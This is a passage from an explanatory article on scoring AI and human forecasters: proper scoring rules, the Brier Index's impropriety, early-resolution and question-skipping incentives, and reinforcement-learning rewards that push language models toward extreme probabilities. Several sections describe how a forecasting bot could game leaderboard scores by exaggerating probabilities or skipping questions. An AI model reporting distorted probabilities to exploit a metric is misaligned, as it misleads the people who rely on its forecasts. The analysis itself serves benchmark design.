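They then changed the score so that, for patterns of each size, it adds a penalty for the wrong strength to a penalty for poor correlation with the truth. Under ordinary squared error, a model can reduce the correlation penalty by making its patterns weaker than the real ones. The new score removes that gain, so the best forecast has realistic strength even when the correlation is low. After about 26 GPU-days of further training with the new score, the finest detail GraphCast could properly represent shrank from 1,250 km to 160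 km, and its forecasts of tropical cyclones and extreme winds improved.

The blurred forecast was good by the standard of squared error. Someone who wants next week's temperature with the smallest typical error should prefer it, but not someone who needs to know how strong the wind could get, who may be misled by rankings based on squared error. Subich and colleagues warn that standard comparisons of weather models can make better smoothing look like skill.

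### The case for absolute error

Many people favour absolute error because it is easy to read. It has the same units as the forecast, so an average error of 3 days means that forecasts were 3 days off on average. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that the square root of the mean squared error can't be read this way, because it is always equal to or larger than the average absolute error. They still rescaled the average Brier score, rather than using absolute error, when they wanted a readable headline number for ForecastBench. The table of three forecasters shows why. An average error of 0.22 is easier to understand than a Brier score of 0.15, but the forecaster with the 0.22 is the one who gave no chance to 16 events that happened. For quantities, organisers can publish the absolute error for readers and rank by another score.

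The other argument for absolute error is that it is less sensitive to outliers. This matters little on yes/no questions, where no error can be larger than 1, but more on numeric questions, where squaring lets one very large error outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. The drawback is that the median can stay the same however extreme the outliers are. If the longest possible strike lasted 150 days instead of 15, the forecaster's mean would rise from 6 days to 33, but the median would still be 3. A forecaster scored on absolute error therefore has no reason to work out how long the longest strike could be.

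Scaled absolute error can also be very sensitive to outliers. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) compared forecasting models on 47 electricity series. One of them, from Danish hydropower, hardly ever changed, so the denominator of its MASE was almost zero. This single series raised the average MASE of two neural models to around a million. When the study ranked the models on each series and averaged the ranks, its conclusion was the same with or without the Danish series.

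Organisers who worry about outliers but don't want the median can use the Huber loss, which squares small errors and grows only in proportion to large ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) shows that this loss has its own functional, with the median and the mean as limiting cases. If the switch comes at errors of 5 days, the best report for the strike is 5 days. The organiser's choice of switching point therefore still determines which functional the loss rewards.

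Scores for single-number forecasts give a forecaster no reason to report its uncertainty. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained it 79.1% of the time. A benchmark that collected only the models' best guesses could not have detected this overconfidence.

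## Brier score and log score: the same best answer, different penalties

As the reported probability changes, expected absolute error follows a straight line, while the expected Brier and log scores follow curves that are best at the probability the forecaster believes. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier (1950) with first looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952.

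### Why both reward honesty

Take a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports f. Like any squared error, the Brier score has an expected value equal to the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the report and the mean, which here is p:

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise.

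The expected log score is p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f). As f rises, it changes at the rate

p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (p − f) / (f(1 − f))

This is positive when f is below p and negative when f is above p, so the expected score rises until f reaches p and then falls. The only best report is again p.

The same formulas give the cost of a wrong report, meaning how much worse it does on average than the honest one. For the Brier score the cost is (f − p)². For the log score it is

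p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. For the forecaster who gives OpenAI a 70% chance of filing, the costs are:

| Report | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 80% | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 0.778 |
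| 100% | 0.090 | infinite |

When the true probability is 70%, the Brier score gives forecasts of 50% and 90% the same expected penalty because both are 20 points off. Under the log score, the extra expected penalty for forecasting 90% instead of 70% is almost twice that for forecasting 50%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that whenever two forecasts are equally far above and below the true probability, the log score gives the less confident one a better expected score.

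Small Brier penalties are also hard to distinguish from other changes in the score. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, notes that reporting 20% when the true chance is 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07 when the true chance itself rises from 10% to 20%. In Hoessly's simulations of 300 events, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts had a median Brier score of 0.167. Random errors of up to 20 points raised the median only to 0.179, while luck alone moved the perfect forecaster's score between 0.144 and 0.190. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of that luck.

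### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose a bank's true chance of failing this quarter is 2%. Forecaster A says 0.1% and forecaster B says 7%.

| | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) | **0.0004** | 0.041 |
| B (7%) | 0.0025 | **0.026** |

A wins on the Brier score and B wins on the log score, and more data will not settle the matter. Over 1,000 such questions, about 20 events happen. A's Brier scores then add up to about 20.0 and B's to 22.1, while A's log scores add up to −139 and B's to −124. (An honest forecaster would get 19.6 and −98.)

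B scores better than A on the 20 events that happen and slightly worse on each of the 980 that don't. When an event happens, B's forecast of 7% beats A's 0.1% by only 0.13 under the Brier score, because both forecasts were far from 1. Under the log score, the difference is 4.2, because B gave the event 70 times as much probability as A.

Whether A or B is the better forecaster depends on who is using the forecast. Suppose a depositor can insure against the bank's failure for 1% of the loss. Insurance is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 1%, so A's forecast wrongly leads this depositor to go without it. If insurance costs 5% of the loss, B's forecast wrongly leads the depositor to buy it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes scores that each measure the loss of one such decision maker, who acts when the probability passes a threshold θ.

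Both scores are sums of these losses over every threshold between 0 and 1. If all thresholds count equally, the sum is half the Brier score. If threshold θ has weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), the sum is the log score with its sign reversed, and a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. A misleads everyone with a threshold between 0.1% and 2%, and B misleads everyone between 2% and 7%. B does worse on the Brier score because its band is wider, but A does worse on the log score because the thresholds in its band have more weight.

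This makes the choice of score a value judgement, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues. Its example is extreme weather. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the chance of a disaster is 2% has made a serious mistake, and the log score penalises it heavily. The Brier score penalises it slightly less than reporting 72% instead of 70% on the OpenAI question.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score and FutureEval uses the log score, so a system like A would do better on the first leaderboard and a system like B on the second, even if each made the same forecasts on both. It would be hard to show on either leaderboard that A is worse than an honest forecaster. Showing this by a margin of two standard errors would take about 420 questions like this one under the log score and about 870 under the Brier score, while the spring 2026 bot tournament had 297 questions of all kinds.

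### Limits on extreme forecasts

Because the log score's penalty is infinite, one wrong forecast of 0% outweighs any number of good ones when scores are added up. Metaculus therefore accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%. The penalty is still severe near these limits. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the log score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if they are wrong.

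A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.01% does best by reporting 0.1%, the nearest permitted value, because the expected log score falls steadily as the report moves away from the belief. The limit lowers this forecaster's expected score by 0.0007, or 0.07 points after Metaculus multiplies by 100, which is negligible in a tournament where the winning bots score more than 5,000 points. The loss of information matters more, because the platform can no longer distinguish a forecaster who believes the chance is one in a thousand from one who believes it is one in a million.

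A different way of avoiding infinite penalties does distort forecasts. Some developers let the forecaster report any probability but put a floor under the score, so that if the event happens, a report below 0.1% scores the same as 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, shows that this floored score is not proper. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.05%, reporting 0.05% and reporting 0% get the same penalty if the event happens. If it does not happen, 0% gets a perfect score and 0.05% scores slightly worse, so the forecaster does better by reporting 0%.

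Forecasters whose beliefs are slightly above the floor can also gain by reporting zero. A forecaster who believes 0.2% expects a score of −0.0144 from reporting that honestly and −0.0138 from reporting zero, and reporting zero also gives a better expected score for any other belief below about 0.27%. Limiting reports at both ends, as Metaculus does, avoids the problem, because a forecaster who wants to say 0% has to say 0.1% and gets no bonus for false certainty. The Brier score needs neither a floor nor limits on reports.

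### Distributions over numbers

On a numeric question the forecaster submits a curve, and the log score is the logarithm of the curve's height (its density) at the outcome. Metaculus limits the penalty here too, by adding a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, on a scale where a completely flat forecast has a height of about 1. The worst possible score inside the question's range is therefore ln 0.01, or about −4.6. Metaculus also stops curves from rising above about 35. If the outcome falls outside the range, it scores the probability the forecaster gave to that side of the range, as it would on a yes/no question.

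The flat layer holds about 1% of the total probability. If the platform adds it to the submitted forecast, a forecaster who wants 3% spread evenly to cover surprises should spread only about 2% in the submission. The effect is small, but it is another case where the best submission differs slightly from what the forecaster believes.

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the rail strike lasts 10 days. One forecaster gave 10% to 10 days and split the rest between 9 and 11. Another gave 12% to 10 days and 88% to 40 days. The second forecaster gets the better log score, −2.12 against −2.30.

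Most people would say that the first forecaster did better, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) agrees. It turns the numeric question into a series of yes/no questions, "Will the strike last at most x days?", for every x, and adds up their Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, builds scores for numeric outcomes in this way from scores for binary ones. The construction also proves that the CRPS is proper, because the honest probability gives the best expected Brier score at each x, so the honest distribution gives the best expected total. In the strike example, the first forecaster's CRPS is 0.4 days and the second's is 23 days (lower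 is better).

For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error. For any forecast, it is twice the average pinball loss across all quantiles, so benchmarks that average the pinball losses of a few quantiles are computing an approximate CRPS. The approximation leaves out the tails. If a benchmark asks for nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, a forecaster has no reason to work out whether the longest 5% of strikes would last 20 days or 200.

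Even the full CRPS is lenient about tails, because it adds up Brier scores across the whole range of outcomes. If a strike has a 2% chance of lasting more than 100 days and the forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds about 0.0004 to the expected score for each day of the range where the gap is that large.

Metaculus justifies the log density in its FAQ on the grounds that it is proper and behaves much like the yes/no log score, which penalises misplaced confidence far more than it rewards justified confidence. Only the second point distinguishes it from the CRPS, which is also proper. A stronger reason to use the log density on a platform with many kinds of question is that the CRPS is in the question's units. Measuring the strike in hours instead of days makes every CRPS 24 times as large, and organisers who combine scores across questions must find some way to add days to dollars. Under the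 log density, changing the units shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount, so the differences between forecasters don't change.

The drawback of the log density is noise. Forecasters with almost identical curves can get quite different scores if one has a narrow peak that happens to fall at the outcome, and it takes many questions for such luck to even out.

### Multiple choice and open answers

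On multiple-choice questions, the log score uses only the probability given to the correct option, while the multi-option Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), the log score and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper scores that use only the correct option's probability when there are more than two options. If two forecasters both give the winner of an election 50%, but the first puts the remaining 50% on one rival and the second splits it evenly between two, their log scores are equal but their Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.375.

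The multi-option Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes/no question it is double the ordinary score. A reader who compares a multi-option score of 0.63 from one paper with a ForecastBench score could wrongly conclude that the model is worse than a coin flip.

If the options have an order, such as ranges of inflation, organisers can use the ranked probability score, which *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes as a generalisation of the Brier score. It compares cumulative probabilities, as the CRPS does, so it penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

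Open-ended questions have no list of options. In *OpenForecaster*, a project that trains models on such questions, the model gives one answer and a probability u that it is correct. The score is 1 − (1 − u)² if the answer is correct and −u² if it is not. If the model's actual confidence in its answer is q, its expected score is 2qu − u², which is highest at u = q, where it equals q². The model therefore maximizes its expected score by giving its most likely answer and reporting its actual confidence in it.

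### Training models on the scores

Developers also use these scores as rewards when training models with reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, each answer gets a reward once the outcome is known, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A strictly proper reward should lead the model to report honest probabilities, but the training method can undo this.

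Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score as its reward, on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and later on another 100,000 computer-generated questions. They tested it on 1,265 later questions. An ensemble of seven runs improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190. It also reduced calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened after sorting the forecasts into ten groups, from 0.089 to 0.062. Polymarket's prices did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

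The standard training algorithm, GRPO, gave much worse forecasts. The resulting model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for its group of answers, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, only 7.9% of the forecasts were that extreme.

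For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model has given two answers, 85% and 95%. Both are 5 points off, so training should favour neither. If the event happens, 95% has the better Brier score by 0.02, and if it does not, 85% is better by 0.18. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these gaps cancel out, since 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal. The 95% answer then scores better nine times out of ten and worse by the same margin the other time, so training pushes the model upwards, as absolute error would.

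Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several options and worked out which probabilities the divided reward favours when the group of answers is large. On a yes/no question, if the model's answers cluster closely around an honest 70%, their formula gives a target of about 84%, and the target moves further from 70% as the model follows it. With several options, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between options.

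They tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, using 797 forecasts about Polymarket events from spring 2026. With a log reward, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the multi-option Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779. With a Brier reward, the score worsened from 0.673 to 0.763, although roughly half of that change came from answers without a usable probability. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's top choice was right, did not change significantly in either case, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown the decline.

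It is less clear whether the Brier score or the log score is the better reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions with five different strictly proper rewards and tested each version on 965 others. All five versions beat the untrained model. In the first set of runs, the models trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best of the five on the score they were trained on.

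That pattern did not hold when the Brier and log versions were each trained three times. On average, the log version was slightly ahead on both scores (0.1651 against 0.1662 on Brier) and better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066. Two of its three runs were far better calibrated than any Brier run, but the third was no better than a typical Brier run, so the calibration advantage is likely but not certain.

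One of the other rewards gives nearly all its weight to decision thresholds close to 50%, so it rewards the model little for distinguishing 2% from 10%. The model trained with it had a calibration error of 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 post written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier penalty is capped and so varies less from answer to answer. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 runs limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which avoided the largest log penalties and may be why they did not have this instability.

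Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward, then evaluated it on a rescaled log score, where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Training on one proper score therefore improved the other, which is reassuring for developers who enter contests with different scores.

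It is still unclear whether the training improves calibration enough to justify the resources it takes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing it with simply correcting a model's probabilities afterwards, using the same data and amount of compute for both.

### The case for each score

The best argument for the Brier score is that no single question can dominate the ranking. Suppose two bots are tied, and one gives an event a 0.1% chance while the other gives it 5%. If the event happens, the log score separates them by about 390 points on Metaculus's scale, more than twice the 149 points between first and second place in the spring 2026 tournament. Under the Brier score the gap is about 0.1, roughly the same as the gap between forecasts of 70% and 56% for an event that happened.

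The Brier score can also handle forecasts of 0% and 100%, which people do submit. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found them often enough in its data that ranking forecasters by log score would have required adjusting their forecasts first. Finally, as Hoessly notes, the Brier score always gives a better expected score to the forecast closer to the true probability, so its results are easy to explain.

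The argument for the log score is that percentage points are a poor measure of closeness when events are rare. A forecast of one in a thousand when the true probability is one in fifty is wrong by a factor of 20, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with rare events, suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

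The log score also does not depend on how organisers divide up their questions. If two independent events both happen, a forecaster who gave them 70% and 60% on separate questions gets the same total as one who gave 42% to a single question about both, because ln 0.7 + ln 0.6 = ln 0.42. Under the Brier score, the total penalty is 0.25 for the separate questions and 0.34 for the combined one.

For a benchmark that mostly asks about elections and inflation, the choice between the two scores matters less than these arguments suggest. In the 2026 comparison of rewards, the Brier score and the log score ranked the six models in the same order, except that the top two swapped places. That swap changes the winner, which may be most of what a leaderboard's readers care about. For a benchmark about pandemics or bank failures, the log score with limits on the reported probabilities is the better choice,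 because a system could ignore rare disasters and lose almost nothing under the Brier score.

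## How rescaling and averaging can change what a score rewards

Leaderboards rarely show raw Brier or log scores. Organisers convert them into points or percentages, average them over the life of a question, and combine them across questions. Any of these steps can turn a strictly proper score into one that rewards exaggerated forecasts, or give forecasters a reason to leave questions unanswered.

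### Straight and curved rescaling

An organiser can safely add a constant to a strictly proper score or multiply it by a positive constant. Statisticians call this an affine transformation. For a score S and constants a and b, with b above zero,

E[a + b × S] = a + b × E[S]

so the report with the best expected score before the change still has the best one afterwards.

The Baseline score on Metaculus is an affine transformation of the log score, chosen so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A forecast of 70% earns 48 points if the event happens and loses 74 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects to gain about 12 points by reporting 70% and to lose about 10 by reporting 90%.

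The added constant can differ between questions and even depend on the outcome, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. But a multiplier that depends on the outcome can change the forecaster's best report. If an organiser counts a question double when it resolves Yes, a forecaster who believes the probability of Yes is 50% does best by reporting 67%, because the Yes case now has twice the weight of the No case.

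The equation generally fails for a curved function g, such as the square root, because the expected value of g(S) differs from g applied to the expected value of S. Suppose the forecaster who believes that OpenAI has a 70% chance of filing is scored by the square root of the Brier score. An honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and the square root of that is 0.46. But the square roots of the two possible scores, 0.09 and 0.49, are 0.3 and 0.7, which have an expected value of 0.42. On a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute error, so the forecaster's best report is 100%.

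### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute adopted a curved rescaling as ForecastBench's headline number. Kučinskas and colleagues had found that decision-makers were confused by a score on which lower is better. Their Brier Index takes the square root and flips the scale:

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%

The post that introduced the index said that since it always rises when the Brier score improves, "it is also strictly proper". Readers objected, and one pointed out in the comments that with a single question the index is just absolute error, reversed so that higher is better. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed. In an addendum of 5 March, one day after the leaderboard's files switched to the new metric, it withdrew the claim and thanked Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti for finding the error.

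Rescaling a score with a curved function can change which forecast has the best expected score, even if the function always rises and so keeps any two known scores in the same order. The forecaster has to choose before the outcome is known, when each forecast has several possible scores.

With one question, an honest 70% has an expected index of 58%, and a report of 100% has one of 70%.

Now take two independent questions, each with a 70% chance, and suppose the forecaster reports f on both. Both events happen with probability 0.49, exactly one happens with probability 0.42, and neither happens with probability 0.09. The expected root is

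0.49 × (1 − f) + 0.42 × √(((1 − f)² + f²) / 2) + 0.09 × f

| Report on both questions | Expected Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 70% (honest) | 56.4% |
| 80% | 58.5% |
| 90% | 60.1% |
| 100% | **61.3%** |

The best common report is still 100%, and no pair of different reports does better. With three questions, the best report drops to about 87%.

The exaggeration helps because the square root is steepest near zero. Cutting the average Brier score from 0.01 to 0 adds 10 points to the index, while cutting it from 0.26 to 0.25 adds only 1. Forecasters therefore gain from gambling on a nearly perfect average, which they can do by reporting extreme probabilities. As the number of questions grows, good and bad luck cancel out, so a forecaster can do little to make the average more variable.

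In the addendum's calculation for ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best report is already very close to the truth. Extending the formula above to ten questions gives a best report of about 72%. The exaggeration is roughly inversely proportional to the number of questions, so with 100 questions it is about 0.2 percentage points.

This assumes the questions are independent. If all ten depended on the same event, they would behave like one question and the best report would be 100% again. Kučinskas and colleagues accept that many questions are related, but point out that ForecastBench covers many domains and scores each model on hundreds of questions. Its repeated forecasts on the same data series reduce the effective number of questions, but a few dozen independent questions are enough to make the distortion negligible.

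The distortion also affects only people who care about the index itself, such as a developer whose bonus depends on their system's index. It does not affect anyone who cares only about rank, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the root, so the forecaster with the lowest average Brier score always has the highest index.

Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would change the ranking, because the average would then be one minus the mean absolute error. Of the three forecasters with the same information, the one who said 100% and 0% would win with 78%. The calibrated one, who said 90% and 40%, would score 70%. Taking the root after averaging gives the calibrated forecaster 61% and the other 53%.

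Organisers could run into the same problem by averaging separate indexes for two groups of questions. Suppose one system has a Brier score of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions, and another has 0.09 on both. The second system has the better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.10. But the first has indexes of 80% and 60%, and the second has 70% on both, so both have an average index of 70%.

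A rescaling can change how large a gap looks even if it preserves the ranking. In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3% on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8%, a gap that may look modest. Good Judgment converted these figures back to Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059, and described the AI's error as about 50% larger.

The new scale also moved the date on which the institute expected AI to catch up with the superforecasters from March to May 2027. Both dates came from fitting a straight line to the best models' scores over time, first using Brier scores and then the Brier Index. Lowering the Brier score from 0.11 to 0.10 adds 1.5 points to the index, while lowering it from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7. Steady progress on the index therefore means that the Brier score improves more and more slowly, which gives a later date.

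Kučinskas and colleagues said they had no strong evidence that progress was closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other. The two-month shift was small compared with the uncertainty, as the 95% interval for the new date, May 2027, ran from April 2026 to May 2028. The shift was also smaller than the effect of new data. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger had used Brier scores and the same straight-line method in *How well can large language models predict the future?* to project parity for November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, ten months earlier than the May 2027 projection but within its interval.

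### Questions that can resolve early

Many platforms let forecasters update their forecasts while a question is open, then average each forecaster's scores over that time. On Metaculus's main site, a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and counts in proportion to how long it stood. Metaculus chose this method to encourage forecasters to keep their forecasts up to date.

Averaging scores over time needs care with questions such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only at the end. Suppose the platform averages the score from the opening day until the question resolves. The first week's forecast makes up the whole score if the question resolves Yes after a week, but hardly counts if it resolves No after several years. Because the weight on the early forecast depends on the outcome, the forecaster has an incentive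 to exaggerate the chance of Yes.

Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who is forecasting whether they will lose their job this year. Alex has a performance review this week, with a 20% chance of failing it and losing the job immediately. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of losing the job at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) and 5% for the other 51 weeks. Alex could instead report 99% this week and 5% afterwards. The table gives the Baseline scores for both strategies. In the columns marked "truncated", Metaculus has corrected for early resolution.

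| Outcome | Chance | Honest | Gamed | Honest, truncated | Gamed, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired this week | 20% | −106 | +99 | −2 | +2 |
| Fired at year's end | 4% | −328 | −324 | −328 | −324 |
| Not fired | 76% | +92 | +80 | +92 | +80 |
| **Expected score** | | **+36** | **+68** | **+56** | **+48** |

Without the correction, reporting 99% gains Alex 205 points in the 20% of cases where the review goes badly. It loses only 12 points in the 76% of cases where Alex keeps the job, because the first week is then one of 52. Reporting 93% would be slightly better, with an expected score of about +70.

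To correct for this, which it calls score truncation, Metaculus gives everyone a score of 0 for each day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. The first week then counts for 1/52 of the total whatever happens. This is the same as treating each week as a separate question with a fixed weight, and it makes the honest strategy the better one again. However, forecasters who correctly predict an early Yes get tiny scores, which can look unfair to them.

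Not every platform made this correction. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software, averaged Brier scores only up to the day a question resolved. They considered a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes within two weeks, which would otherwise resolve No after a year. If t is the chance of an early Yes and i is the early period's share of the full schedule, the best report during that period is

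t / (t + (1 − t) × i)

Here t is 0.1 and i is 2/52, so a forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%. For a 1% chance of a Yes on the first day of a two-year question, the formula gives 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen's paper gives 99.86%, but that figure comes from entering 1% as 1.)

Distortions this large occur only when there is a sudden early deadline. When the chance of Yes was 60% during the first half of a question and zero afterwards, reporting 75% instead of 60% gave the best expected score, improving it from 0.168 to 0.15. Sempere and Lawsen argued that even if forecasters in the original Good Judgment Project had exploited the flaw, gains of this size could not explain why its superforecasters beat rival teams by 35% to 72%.

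Sempere and Lawsen also looked for signs that forecasters were responding to the incentive. On a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the crowd's initial probability was much higher than simple rules of thumb suggested. They doubted that anybody was exaggerating on purpose, and suggested that forecasters can learn habits that score well without knowing why. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one question and the crowd may just have overestimated the chance.

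Truncation does not stop impatience from distorting forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, who wrote that a Yes on an antitrust question would bring a lot of points soon, while the question would resolve No only in about five years, when they probably wouldn't care. A forecaster who discounts future points this way has a reason to exaggerate the chance of Yes under any score.

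FutureEval avoids the time-averaging problem by using spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment. ForecastBench also takes a single set of forecasts per round, but it updates its leaderboard nightly as questions resolve, which creates a similar problem across questions. One of its market questions from September 2025 asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A Yes would count as soon as it happened, but a No can't count until 2030, when developers will have replaced today's models. A developer who cares only about this year's ranking would therefore do best to report 100%. The gain on such an unlikely event would be tiny, but it would be larger for events with a reasonable chance of happening soon. Organisers could remove the incentive by counting each question only after its scheduled closing date, even if it resolves earlier.

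### Rewards for waiting

Averaging over time can also reward forecasters for starting late, because most questions become easier as news comes in. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) found that most research on forecasting tournaments had averaged each person's Brier scores only over the days after their first forecast. Someone who waits until the last week is then scored only on the easier days, but is compared with people who were also scored on the harder ones.

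Three studies had instead filled in the missing days with the average score of everyone who had made a forecast by then. Latecomers still benefit, because the average improves as the others learn more. Schuler and colleagues propose filling the missing days with the score for giving every outcome equal probability, so forecasters benefit from starting as soon as they can do better than chance.

Their preferred score also gives more weight to later days, because they consider errors less excusable when more information is available. They prove that it is strictly proper. The weights depend on the calendar, not the outcome, so they act as fixed multipliers. But the formula divides by the total weight of the days the question was open. If a Yes can close the question early, this total depends on the outcome, and the score has the same problem as Good Judgment Open's.

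In data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, scores that took timing into account led to different conclusions about who was good at forecasting. Probability training and teamwork, which earlier research had credited with improving accuracy, may not have improved the time-weighted score.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A forecaster with a good average Brier score can protect it by avoiding uncertain questions. Suppose the average is 0.09. An honest forecaster expects to score exactly 0.09 on a question with a 10% or 90% chance, and a higher, and so worse, score on anything closer to 50%. Sempere and Lawsen show that this forecaster should skip every question with a chance between 10% and 90%, even if they know the chance exactly. Any report strictly between 30% and 70% would worsen the average whatever happens, since even the more favorable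 outcome would score above 0.09.

Comparing forecasters with the crowd reduces the incentive to skip uncertain questions, because those are hard for everyone, but forecasters still have a reason to skip questions on which the crowd is nearly right. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, reporting 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. A forecaster who usually beats the crowd by 0.05 would lower their average by answering. If they skip the question, the platform loses a perfect forecast.

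Averages also favour people who answer few questions and get lucky. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. When it then required at least 30, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40.

When Metaculus ranks forecasters by average score, it gives anyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary questions, each with a score of 0, to bring them up to 40. This is the same as dividing the total score by 40 or by the number of questions answered, whichever is larger. Up to 40 questions, the ranking works like a sum, so every answer with a positive expected score helps. Beyond 40, it works like an average, so a forecaster who averages +20 over 40 questions and answers another with an expected score of +10 should expect their average to fall to about 19.8. Metaculus acknowledges that this may discourage strategic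 users from answering. It also has a separate leaderboard that adds up Baseline scores, which rewards forecasters who answer many questions.

When scores are summed, skipping a question earns 0, so a forecaster gains by answering any question with an expected score above 0, even if that lowers its average. FutureEval's sum of peer scores kept winstonBot and another bot, futuresearch, out of the top five in spring 2026. Metaculus reported that futuresearch also had a top-five average but answered only 51 questions and came 41st. To match the winner's 5,442 points, it would have needed an average of about 107 points per question, while the winner averaged 19.

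It is hard to say whether this was unfair to futuresearch. If its scores varied as much as the winner's, its average had a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with less than 4 for the winner. But the sum does not distinguish a worse bot from one that was offline or started late. Preseen-Chestnut, which finished fifth, answered about 228 of the 297 questions. If it had kept up its average on all 297, it would have scored about 5,420 points, within about 20 points of the winner.

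Summing relative scores rewards forecasters for answering questions they know nothing about, as long as they can see others' forecasts. If two rivals report 60% and 80%, their average Brier score is 0.10 if the event happens and 0.50 if it does not. Someone who copies the average forecast, 70%, gets 0.09 or 0.49, and so beats the average score either way. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this holds in general for the Brier score, and that a forecaster with no information should therefore copy the crowd instead of skipping the question. Metaculus limits copying by initially hiding the crowd's forecast, and it normally takes spot scores when it reveals that forecast.

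### Filling in missing forecasts

An organiser who fills in missing forecasts sets the score for skipping a question. If a skipped question gets a peer score of 0, the bot receives the average score of the rivals who answered. A bot that expects to do worse than its rivals on some topic, such as sports, should therefore skip those questions, even if its forecasts would be better than chance.

ForecastBench treats each unanswered question as a forecast of 50%. According to Dominus, it also excludes any model that answers fewer than 95% of the questions from the leaderboard. A 50% forecast always gets a Brier score of 0.25, and no honest forecast has a worse expected score, so skipping a question never has a better expected score than answering it honestly, however strong the competition. If the organisers want every system to answer every question, filling gaps with 50% is better than filling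 them with zeros on the peer scale.

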